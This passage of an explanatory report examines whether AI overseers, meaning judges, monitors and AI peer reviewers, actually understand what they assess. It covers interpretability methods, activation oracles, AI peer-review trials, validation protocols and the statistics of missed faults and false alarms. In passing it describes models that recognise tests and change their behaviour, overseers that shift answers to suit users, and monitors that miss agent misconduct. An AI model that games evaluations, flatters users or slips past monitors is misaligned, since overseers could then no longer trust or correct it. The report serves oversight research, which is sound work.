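| False answer mentioned in a neutral sentence | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| False answer asserted | −0.35 | 0.21 |

Asserting the false answer had a much larger effect than mentioning it, so the models weren't simply reacting to an extra word. Strengthening the representation of the answer that a model hadn't chosen also pushed it towards that answer in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model and task. These figures count any movement towards that answer, even if the model's answer stayed the same, and chance would give about 50 per cent. Yalon and colleagues haven't yet compared these representations with what the models were writing, so some of them may just reflect reasoning text that was already about Paris or London.

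They then tested whether the models could report on their own states. Each model saw 30 questions, labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant one of the two answers had been in its own activations, without being told what the labels meant. It then labelled new questions. The models were right between 34 and 54 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. As a check, the researchers altered Gemma's activations without changing the text. When they added a representation of the false answer on factual questions, Gemma rated that answer's dominance as high 47 per cent of the time, up from 17. These results are evidence against the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that models "lack metacognition entirely", but accuracy of 54 per cent at best is too low to rely on an overseer's account of its own state.

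In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) argue, more ambitiously, that something with the same functions as the brain's global workspace has emerged in language models. In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that most of the brain's processing is automatic, while a small part is available for speech, deliberate control and reasoning. The researchers use a tool called the Jacobian lens to look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures the average effect of each activation on the model's eventual output across many contexts.

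Anthropic's researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space. They report that a model can describe its contents, hold a concept there when asked, use it for the intermediate steps of silent reasoning, and pass its contents on to many other calculations. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place it in a band of intermediate layers. Both helped to develop global workspace theory and wrote their commentary at Anthropic's invitation, and Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* repeats a small example on an open model and adds that the result doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

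A workspace of this kind would make an overseer's internal deliberation easier to study. If the concept of a sign error appeared in the J-space before an overseer rejected a calculation, and removing it reversed the verdict, that would be good evidence that the overseer had found the error. The concept's absence would be weaker evidence that the overseer had missed the error, because the model does most of its processing outside the J-space. Researchers would also have to rule out that the concept had appeared by mistake or in response to a surface cue.

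### Asking another model what the activations mean

Probes need labelled examples of whatever the researcher is looking for. An activation oracle is meant to be more flexible. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. The oracle is usually a further-trained copy of the model it examines. If the oracle worked well, a researcher could ask it whether an overseer had noticed a mistake or had favoured an answer because of who wrote it.

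*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested the publicly released oracles for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and found them at or near chance on three tasks:

- The oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem from activations recorded before the model began its answer. It gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was.
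- A model had changed its answer to suit the user's preference and then justified it without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't reliably tell this reasoning from reasoning that the user hadn't influenced.
- A logic puzzle lacked a key piece of information. The oracle couldn't identify what was confusing the model.

The second task closely matches what a user would want to know about an overseer with a clean rationale. The oracles' answers were also often too vague to check, and when the researchers pressed for detail, the oracles confidently made things up.

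The researchers chose these tasks because the answer can't be inferred from the nearby text. An oracle is trained largely to predict the words around an activation, so it can recover and paraphrase those words, which they call text inversion. It can also answer from its own general knowledge, as it mostly did when they asked about topics censored in Chinese models.

Oracles do work in some narrower settings. The same researchers found that oracles could detect subtle steering before it showed in the text. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026), four oracles had to name a word that a model had been trained to keep secret, and all four beat the one-in-twenty rate expected by chance. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training can give oracles new blind spots for particular concepts.

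As a check, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) suggests training a second model on the same questions but giving it the preceding text instead of the activations. If the second model does equally well, the oracle adds nothing for monitoring. An oracle is also itself a language model, so anyone who uses one to justify trusting an overseer first has to show that the oracle can be trusted.

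### Closed models

All of these methods require access to a model's activations, so only the developer of a closed model such as GPT-5.4, or someone the developer gives access to, can use them on that model. Pradhan and Goley faced this limit. They tested the behaviour of six models but looked inside only two, both open.

Results from open models may not carry over to other models. Mukherjee and Sitaram fitted a probe on some judges and applied it to another. On LLMBar, the probe's agreement with people was 8 percentage points higher than the judge's own, but on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2 the probe did slightly worse than the judge's verdicts.

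## Reports from overseers in use

Few people who rely on an overseer can inspect its activations, so most judge it by its record. A record from real use covers the cases that matter to the user, which a benchmark may not. But the organisation that runs the overseer usually supplies the record, and it leaves out errors nobody noticed.

### Alarms and misses

People review the sessions that OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents marks as suspicious. Their reviews show how often an alarm was right, but very little about the sessions that the monitor passed. If *a* is the number of confirmed alarms, *b* the number of false alarms and *m* the number of misses, then

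$$\text{alarms that were right}=\frac{a}{a+b},\qquad \text{misconduct caught}=\frac{a}{a+m}$$

Suppose reviewers confirm 40 of 50 alarms. The monitor caught 80 per cent of the misconduct if it missed 10 other cases, but only 10 per cent if it missed 360. The company can't tell which from its files, because nobody has counted *m*. Staff can report bad sessions, but this finds only the misses that someone happened to notice. Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions is better, although the sample may have to be very large if misconduct is rare.

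It can also be unclear who would act on an alarm. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes an analysis of what AI developers disclose about who is responsible for their internal agents. The analysis found a named role for approving temporary use of a model before an audit ends, but none for withdrawing the model. Someone inside the company may well have that job. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to assess and report catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but outsiders can't see who does this either.

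Other organisations that use AI have similar trouble. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release and described validated methods for doing so as still at an early stage.

### Anthropic's model-rated index

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads". The figure was 26 per cent for August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The company acknowledges that its own models made the ratings.

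The model here judges who led a piece of work, which is hard to define even for the people involved. It might give Claude too much credit because Claude wrote most of the text in the records, even if an engineer made the important decision in one short message. It might also favour models from its own family, as some model judges do. A constant bias would distort the level of the index more than its rise, but the bias might grow as Claude writes more of the records. Staff could test this by rating a random sample of the work themselves before seeing the models' ratings.

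### Feedback on peer reviews at ICLR

Scientific conferences have published more detailed trials. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built for the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) to judge peer reviews rather than the papers themselves. Five instances of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, running partly in sequence and partly in parallel, looked for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers then received private suggestions, which they could ignore.

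The researchers randomly selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and used another 22,364 as a control group. The system sent feedback on 18,946 of the selected reviews. It judged that 2,692 needed none, and its automatic checks blocked the feedback on the other 829. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6 per cent revised their reviews, compared with 9.4 per cent in the control group. Even if nobody revised the selected reviews that got no feedback, the rate for all selected reviews would still be 22 per cent, so the feedback clearly caused revisions.

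It is less clear that the feedback improved the reviews. Two AI researchers compared original and revised versions without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 pairs. However, Thakkar and colleagues drew these pairs from reviewers who had adopted more than 60 per cent of the suggestions. Papers in the feedback group had a slightly higher acceptance rate (32.3 per cent against 30.8), but the difference was not statistically significant.

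These results don't show how often the system was right about a review. The automatic checks, which also used language models, tested whether the feedback was constructive, addressed the reviewer, added something new and had the right format. A separate stage was meant to remove inaccurate feedback. Any problems the system missed would be in the 2,692 reviews it passed or in the comments it ignored in the other reviews.

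The trial also tested mostly the easier part of the job. Nearly all the feedback concerned vagueness, which a judge can often recognise from wording alone. To tell that a reviewer has misunderstood a paper, the judge has to compare the review with the paper. The system seldom attempted this, because its designers required it to be certain and to quote a passage proving the mistake. That rule protects reviewers from false accusations, but it probably also makes the system miss more real misunderstandings.

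### AI reviews of 22,977 papers

The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, went further and gave an AI review to every paper that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how a frontier model examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run code to check mathematics and could search the web for related work. It then wrote a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The reviews were labelled as AI-generated, gave no score, and appeared alongside at least two human reviews.

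The organisers ran the evaluation themselves, and OpenAI donated the computing credits. The survey received 5,834 responses, about 2,000 of them about AI reviews and the rest about human ones. Respondents rated AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the largest advantage was 0.67, for identifying technical errors. But respondents thought AI reviews made more technical errors of their own and gave too much weight to minor points. The survey was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews came from AI, so enthusiasm or hostility towards AI could have affected the ratings.

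Among the reviewers and senior committee members, 46.6 per cent agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4 per cent agreed that it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught. The second figure reflects only the misses that respondents noticed, because a survey can't count flaws that the AI and human reviewers all overlooked.

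To measure directly how often reviews missed errors, Biswas and colleagues had a language model plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. Another model judged whether each review identified the planted error.

| Type of planted error | Number | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 144 | 61.1% | 76.4% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 51.6% | 75.5% |
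| Story | 153 | 35.3% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 173 | 41.6% | 56.7% |
| Significance | 154 | 26.0% | 44.8% |
| All | 783 | 42.9% | 63.9% |

The low score for significance fits the survey's written comments, in which the most frequent complaint was that the system judged novelty and importance poorly. The system may therefore comprehend some of the properties it judges much better than others, although errors about significance might be harder for anyone to spot. Human reviewers can also do badly at this kind of test. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) summarises a test at another machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted.

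The AAAI system's significance stage found 53 per cent of those errors, but the final review included only 45 per cent. An omission from an overseer's rationale is therefore weak evidence that the overseer missed something.

### Checks by people who didn't run the trials

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

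GPT-5.2 got 60.0 per cent on a score combining the three judgements, while the top-rated human reviewer of each paper got 48.2 per cent. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of their criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer raised. A correct, specific and important objection to a technical paper is hard to produce from surface cues, so these results are some of the best evidence from realistic work that overseers can respond to content.

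The comparison did favour the models in one way. The researchers told them to make at most five criticisms and back each with quotations, while the human reviewers had written for journal editors and did not know that anyone would score their evidence. The models might also have seen some of the human reviews in training, because the reviews were public.

The AI reviewers shared several weaknesses, including a poor grasp of the methods used in particular subfields and a tendency to lose track of long papers with many files. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21 per cent of their criticisms, compared with 3 per cent for human pairs, so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second human one.

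In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to language models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71, and the worst, a tool called Reviewer3, found 30. Running the same model three times didn't uncover more errors, but all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration and about reporting all measures and exclusions, and no system's review raised the possibility that the researchers had left something out. The removal left no incorrect text to spot, so a reviewer had to know what the paper should have included.

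The catch rates depend heavily on the choice of errors. The systems found Litvak's first set so easily that he made a harder one. GPT-5.5 also wrote 512 comments to catch its 71 errors, and he didn't measure how many of the other comments were right. This matters because a reviewer can catch many errors by complaining about everything. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests for this by including 15 clean papers in each of two fields, astrophysics and machine learning, along with 45 copies containing errors. But there, too, language models decide which errors a review has caught and which complaints are false. Three judges from different developers were unanimous on 93.5 per cent of the detection verdicts in the first round, but this is weak evidence that the verdicts are right if the judges share the same mistakes.

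### What people do with a verdict

Developers often say that a person makes the final decision. This helps only if the person can tell a good verdict from a bad one. A simple measure is

$$d=P(\text{follow}\mid\text{verdict right})-P(\text{follow}\mid\text{verdict wrong})$$

A person who always follows the overseer has *d* = 0, and so does a person who always ignores it.

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed people political headlines with fact-checks by an early version of ChatGPT. It correctly identified 90 per cent of the false headlines, but its fact-checks didn't significantly improve people's overall ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks written by people did. People became less likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT had wrongly labelled false, and more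 likely to believe false headlines when its fact-check was inconclusive.

The experts in the conference trials were harder to persuade. Only 13.8 per cent of the AAAI reviewers and committee members who responded said that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and 55.6 per cent said that it hadn't. At ICLR, reviewers adopted about 18 per cent of the individual suggestions, by a language model's count. These figures show that the experts didn't follow the overseer automatically, but *d* can't be calculated from them because the totals don't separate reviewers who ignored bad advice from those who ignored good advice.

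Long explanations can make a verdict seem better than it is. Kim, Deng and colleagues describe an experiment at the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information. The same thing may have happened in their own randomised trial at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The trial let some reviewers use language models to understand papers and polish their writing, and barred others from using them at all. Papers under the more permissive policy got reviews about 7 per cent longer, which senior reviewers rated slightly higher, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for length halved the difference. The policy had almost no effect on paper scores or acceptance. Neither study tested whether a confident tone, as opposed to length, makes people accept a wrong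 verdict.

The ICML trial also raises doubts about using human reviews as an independent check. In an anonymous survey, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5 per cent of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. A commercial detector classified only about half of a sample of reviews written under the ban as human-written. The detector makes mistakes, but if many "human" reviews contain a model's judgements, their agreement with an AI reviewer may reflect similarity between models' outputs rather than independent human confirmation.

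NeurIPS has designed a trial for 2026 that should show more about how reviewers use language models. It randomly assigns consenting reviewers to work without a model, with a model and little guidance, or with a model and structured guidance, and it logs what they ask the model. Senior reviewers rate the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. These ratings will measure only perceived quality unless someone also checks the reviews for accuracy.

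### What 25 experts expect to erode

A good record may also lose relevance as the systems under oversight change. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examines this risk. They interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit groups and universities, reviewed the literature and did their own analysis. They concluded that present oversight relies on conditions that are likely to erode unless developers act.

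| What oversight relies on now | How it could erode |
|---|---|
| Models reason in text that people can read | Future models may reason in internal states instead |
| Models have limited ability to game evaluations | Models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour |
| Systems store memories and exchange messages in text | Memories may take less readable forms, or models may keep learning after release |
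| People can interpret some internal representations | Training may change the concepts that models use |

The experts disagreed about several of these points, including whether reasoning in internal states will replace reasoning in text and whether tests designed to tempt a model into misbehaving are meaningful. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says that existing techniques largely work well for today's systems, but warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties involved. The team's LessWrong summary defines "likely" as a 55 to 75 per cent chance of happening before AI research is fully automated. These are informed judgements rather than measurements, though the drop in monitorability that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra fits one of the trends the paper describes.

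An overseer may perform well partly because the agents it monitors write down their plans. Its record with those agents doesn't show whether it understands the task well enough to notice the same misconduct from actions alone.

### Why a record rarely settles the question

Telling comprehension from mimicry requires cases where surface cues point to the wrong verdict and someone knows the right one. Records of overseers in use seldom contain many such cases. Most sessions are harmless and look harmless, and most weak papers have several obvious faults.

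Often nobody establishes the truth afterwards, either. A conference's decision is a poor substitute. Kim, Yoon and colleagues recount that NeurIPS sent about 10 per cent of its submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and 2021, and that each time one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. An AI reviewer that predicted one committee's decisions perfectly would look much worse when compared with the other's. Reports of satisfaction are no better a guide. ICML used a Google tool to give feedback on about 4,500 papers before the 2026 deadline and then surveyed their authors, who can say whether the feedback was useful but can't report a flaw that neither they nor the tool noticed.

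A second source of information sometimes shows how much a check has missed. ICML's automatic test for one kind of forbidden language-model use flagged about 1.5 per cent of the reviews written under the ban, far below the share of reviewers who admitted in the survey to using a model. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the test counted reviews and covered only some violations, while the survey counted reviewers. But the number of flagged reviews would still have been a serious undercount of violations, even though the organisers had designed the test to make false alarms extremely rare.

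A detector can also be tested on older material whose origin is known. When NeurIPS screened 969 position papers with a detector of AI-written text in 2026, 273 received the maximum score. The organisers found this surprisingly high and ran the detector on papers from another conference, including some accepted in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Almost any alarm on the 2022 papers would be false. Such papers can reveal false alarms, but not how much AI-written text the detector misses.

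## What would have to be verified before relying on an overseer

Records of an overseer's use seldom contain cases that separate comprehension from mimicry, so anyone who wants to rely on the overseer has to construct some. Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, offer a detailed proposal for doing this with moral judgement in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026). They distinguish moral performance, or giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, or giving those answers because of morally relevant considerations.

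Comprehension and mimicry are hard to tell apart because of what Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert call the facsimile problem. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), they explain that nothing in a language model's design guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer seems to express. A facsimile gets the answers right without having grounds for them, and an overseer that checks proofs or discharge letters could do the same.

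### Cases where imitation and competence give different answers

Joshua May, a philosopher who co-wrote the roadmap, told his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), that existing tests assume too much. Models have in effect memorised the moral questions that experts have published and the commentary on them. Testers therefore need adversarial questions, meaning new ones that a model will get wrong if it simply guesses what people want to hear.

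One of the roadmap's examples involves artificial insemination and an odd family tree. *Moral evaluations*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Moore and Gottlieb that discusses the facsimile problem, gives a pair of cases on the same theme. A man is infertile without knowing it, he and his wife want a child, and his father agrees to help. In one version, the father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone involved knows and consents.

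The two versions have the same characters and the same result. A system that had learnt to condemn anything resembling incest would probably condemn both. A competent judge would object to the pressure and deceit in the first version but would need another reason to object to the second.

Even the right pair of verdicts wouldn't show that the system is responding to the deceit, because the versions differ in both method and secrecy. A system that approves of anything involving a licensed clinic would give the same verdicts. A tester could add a third version, in which the father donates through the clinic but everyone keeps it from the husband. A system that relies on the clinic should approve this version, while one that responds to deceit should object.

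The roadmap proposes this kind of variation on a large scale. Each question would have many parts that a tester can swap, some morally relevant and others not, to test the sensitivity and invariance of a model's moral judgement. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues also want testers to vary the format, because some models have given opposite answers to the same question when asked for a short written reply instead of a multiple-choice answer. A developer who validates an overseer on multiple-choice answers and then uses it for written comments may be relying on an ability nobody has tested.

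Moral norms vary between cultures and professions, so even with well-designed questions, a tester has to decide whose norms the overseer's verdicts should follow. This hardly matters for an overseer that checks arithmetic, but for one that flags rude or harmful replies, people have to agree on the standard before they can measure how well it does.

### Questioning a model about its verdict

Henselmans and colleagues ran an adversarial test on nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 200 moral dilemmas chosen because they have no clearly right answer. After a model gave its verdict, a judge model identified the type of argument it had used and asked the standard critical questions for that type. For an argument from analogy, for instance, one question is whether the two cases are really alike. Two judge models then scored the replies. The researchers expected a model that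 was only imitating moral reasoning to fail when challenged on the specific steps of its argument.

Most of the models defended themselves well. The judges found at least one outright failure in 3.3 per cent of Qwen 3.6 Plus's defences, but in 54.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Henselmans and colleagues conclude that the strong form of the facsimile hypothesis, which holds that a process based on surface patterns would collapse under such questions, is wrong for this set of dilemmas.

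A weaker form of the concern remains, because a facsimile could have learnt the defence along with the verdict. The training text contains much of what people have written over centuries to defend moral positions against standard objections. The test also doesn't show that the reasons a model defends are the ones that produced its verdict. In the eight models whose reasoning or a summary of it was available, the justification used a different type of argument from the reasoning in at least a fifth of the dilemmas.

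The scoring has weaknesses too. The two judges agreed on 89.6 per cent of their pass-or-fail decisions, and people settled the rest. But only about 18 per cent of defences failed, so much of that agreement could be chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.65. Defences that hedged also tended to score lower. Qualifying a claim after a good objection is sometimes right, and the researchers acknowledge that their scoring doesn't separate justified qualification from evasion.

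### Noticing what nobody has pointed out

Someone who writes a dilemma for a test has already left out most of the irrelevant details. If a four-sentence story mentions that a nurse saw a colleague change a patient's chart, the reader knows that the chart matters. An overseer that monitors a coding agent may get a record hundreds of pages long in which a single, unmarked line matters.

In *Beyond Verdicts* (AAAI-26), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 evaluations of models' moral competence published between 2020 and 2025. Three quarters compared the model's judgements with a reference answer. They judged that only one gave the model raw information and required it to pick out the morally relevant details. They compare the usual practice to "doing 99% of the work on behalf of the model" and then testing it on what remains.

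Irrelevant details seem to make moral judgement harder for models. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) found that models generally did better than non-expert people on standard moral stories, but several did significantly worse than people when the relevant features were mixed with irrelevant details.

Snoswell and colleagues propose giving an evaluating model the unfiltered material that working agents see and produce, including their reasoning and records of their actions. Testers shouldn't cut the material down to the passage where something happens, because they are testing whether the model notices it unprompted, which is almost exactly a monitor's job.

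A tester can separate noticing from judging by giving an overseer the same records twice with different instructions. Suppose 100 records each contain a conflict of interest. An overseer that finds 90 of them when asked about conflicts of interest, but only 40 when asked to review the record, can recognise the problem but often doesn't look for it unless asked. A checklist of specific questions should help that overseer, but it would do little for one that found 40 both times. A checklist also won't cover problems its writer didn't foresee.

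The review found two other gaps that matter for overseers. Only three of the 69 papers tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information, and none investigated whether the models' justifications were the actual basis for their verdicts. A tester can easily fill the first gap by removing an essential fact from some items, allowing "cannot tell" as a verdict, and counting how often the overseer uses it.

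Scoring is harder when nobody has marked the important passages in a long record. Using another model to mark them assumes the ability under test. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) calls this an acute bootstrapping problem, and addresses it by checking whether a model picks out the same moral features in a story after changes that shouldn't matter. Stability isn't enough, because a model that listed "honesty, harm and fairness" for every story would be perfectly stable. Testers can also insert a known event into a real record, which makes scoring easy but may leave the event looking out of place.

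### Five routine checks and a missing sixth

Few organisations that use an overseer will write their own philosophical puzzles. Norman and colleagues drew a shorter procedure from their audit of 21 judges, which they call the Minimum Viable Validation Protocol. It has five steps:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or another chance-corrected measure as the main result, next to any figure for raw agreement.
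2. Show the judge each pair of answers in both orders, and report how far its preference for the first position departs from an even split.
3. Run the judge at least three times on the same items, with its randomness setting (called temperature) at zero and stored responses switched off.
4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one labelled with people's preferences and one with correct answers.
5. If its consistency score is above 0.95, confirm that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

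The fourth step probably exposes a bad choice of judge better than the other steps do. Eleven of the 21 judges moved at least four places in the rankings between benchmarks, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top three on every benchmark.

The limits in the other steps are fairly lenient. A judge that prefers the first answer 59 per cent of the time passes, with a position bias of 0.09. Testing at a temperature of zero can also make a judge seem more consistent than it will be in use. Earlier studies cited by Norman and colleagues found that judges repeated their verdicts more than 95 per cent of the time at a temperature of zero, but as little as 70 per cent at a temperature of one. An overseer that will run at a higher temperature would therefore have to be tested at that temperature.

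The tester never changes the property being judged to check that the verdict changes with it. The second and third steps measure invariance to order and to repetition. The fourth gives indirect evidence of sensitivity to the property, because the judge has to prefer right answers to wrong ones, but the two answers in a benchmark pair usually differ in many other ways. The judge that approves whatever is carefully worded, with a kappa of 0.8, steady verdicts and no position bias, would pass the whole protocol if careful wording correlated with quality in both benchmarks.

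A sixth step would fill the gap. The tester takes items from the overseer's actual work, plants a fault in some, makes harmless edits to others, and reports sensitivity and invariance together. The seven judges of scientific claims that ignored about two thirds of the exaggerations show why this is necessary.

The results also go out of date. Norman and colleagues ran all their tests within five weeks, and they warn that providers sometimes change the models they host without saying so. A user who can't keep the model on a fixed version needs to keep a set of test items and rerun them regularly.

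### Can the overseer take an annotator's place?

An agreement score alone doesn't show whether the agreement is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a yes-or-no test of whether the model represents a group of human annotators as well as a member of that group does.

The test needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items. The tester leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the model each agree with the others. Suppose two doctors and the model call a letter safe, and a third doctor calls it unsafe. When the tester leaves out the third doctor, the model agrees with both of the others and the third doctor agrees with neither, so the model does better on that letter.

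For annotator *j*, let *p<sub>j</sub>* be the share of items on which the model agrees with the rest at least as well as the annotator does, and *q<sub>j</sub>* the share on which the annotator agrees with them at least as well as the model does. Ties count towards both. The model beats annotator *j* if the data show, with statistical significance, that

$$p_j>q_j-\varepsilon$$

and it passes if it beats at least half of the annotators. The allowance *ε* reflects the lower cost of using a model. If *ε* is 0.15, a model with *p<sub>j</sub>* = 0.75 can beat an annotator with *q<sub>j</sub>* = 0.85, so passing doesn't always mean that the model is as good as the people it would replace. Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt.

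The test requires the same people to annotate every item, which rules out many real datasets. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed that requirement. Their version repeatedly draws a panel of *k* human verdicts for each item, replaces one with the model's, and compares the chance-corrected agreement of the two panels. The model passes if it is statistically clear that the mixed panel's agreement, *R<sub>m</sub>*, isn't below the human panel's, *R<sub>h</sub>*, by more than a margin:

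$$R_m>R_h-c\,\frac{k_c}{k}\,(1-R_h)$$

Here *k<sub>c</sub>* is the panel size for which the researchers chose the constant *c*, normally 0.1. With panels of that size and human agreement of 0.6, the margin is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the mixed panel's agreement has to be above 0.56.

With a standard step-by-step prompt, 18 models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35.3 per cent. The figure rose to 47.3 per cent when Omar and colleagues counted each model's best prompt. A user who picks the best prompt should confirm the result on new items, because that prompt may have done well by luck. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that level the annotators have too little agreement for a model to preserve. A model can still pass while disagreeing with a minority of annotators, so they also offer a version that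 tests each group separately.

Both tests reward a model for agreeing with people, so a human simulator would do well on them. They suit questions that people's shared judgement can settle, such as whether a letter sounds kind. For questions of fact, such as whether a dose is right, an overseer also needs to be tested on items whose answers the tester knows independently.

### How much human labelling an overseer can save

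Developers often hope that an overseer will let them estimate a new model's accuracy with very few human labels. They can correct for the overseer's errors. If people label *n* answers with verdicts *h*, and the overseer gives verdicts *J* on those and many more, *N* in all, an estimate of the model's accuracy is

$$\hat{\theta}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J(x_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h(x_i)-J(x_i)\right]$$

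The first term is the overseer's average verdict, and the second corrects that average using the overseer's average error on the labelled answers. The more closely the overseer's verdicts track the human ones, the fewer labels the correction needs. With the best weighting and unlimited overseer verdicts, the number of labels needed for a given precision falls to 1 − *ρ*² times the number needed without the overseer, where *ρ* is the correlation between the two sets of verdicts.

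Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that an overseer no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right. An overseer judges 90 of the 100 correctly, and its ten mistakes are all rejections of correct answers. It therefore rejects 20 answers, only half of which are wrong. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the true ones is 0.44, so a developer who would need 1,000 human labels without the overseer still needs about 560 with it. If some of the ten mistakes are approvals of wrong answers instead, the developer needs more labels.

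This matters most for the newest models, since there may be no overseer more accurate than they are. The ceiling applies to estimates of average accuracy, so it doesn't limit how useful an overseer can be for finding individual mistakes. It also doesn't apply if something, such as a reference solution, makes the overseer more accurate than the model.

### Three hundred planted faults

Planting faults is the most direct way to measure how many an overseer misses. Suppose it catches all 300 faults in a test. If its true miss rate were *p*, and each fault were an independent trial, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. The largest miss rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies

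$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx0.01$$

If an overseer catches all 300 faults in a test, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that it misses no more than about 1 per cent of such faults. A single miss would raise that limit to about 1.6 per cent. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent would require the overseer to catch about 3,000 faults without a miss.

The result holds only for faults like the ones in the test. If all 300 were wrong drug doses, the tester has learnt nothing about missing allergy warnings. Omissions deserve particular attention, as Litvak's test showed. But dividing the 300 faults among more kinds weakens the result for each kind. With 50 faults of each of six kinds, a clean result limits the miss rate for any one kind only to about 6 per cent. Three hundred near-copies of the same fault aren't independent, so the tester may learn little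 more from them than from one.

The test also needs sound items, to expose an overseer that flags everything.

### A million actions, ten of them harmful

A false-alarm rate that looks small in a test can make an overseer unusable when the harm it looks for is rare. Suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and the overseer flags 90 per cent of harmful actions and 1 per cent of harmless ones. It would then flag nine harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones.

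| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 10,000 | 10,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,990 | 989,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

Nine of the 10,009 alarms are real, about one in 1,100. Reviewing them all at two minutes each would take one person 334 hours, more than eight working weeks. A reviewer who has already dismissed a thousand false alarms may well dismiss a real one too. Yet this overseer would score 0.89 out of 1 (0.9 × 0.99) on the measure of monitorability that OpenAI's researchers used.

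For half of its alarms to be real, the overseer could wrongly flag only about nine in every million harmless actions. By the same reasoning as for the planted faults, confirming a rate that low would require it to process about 330,000 harmless actions without a false alarm.

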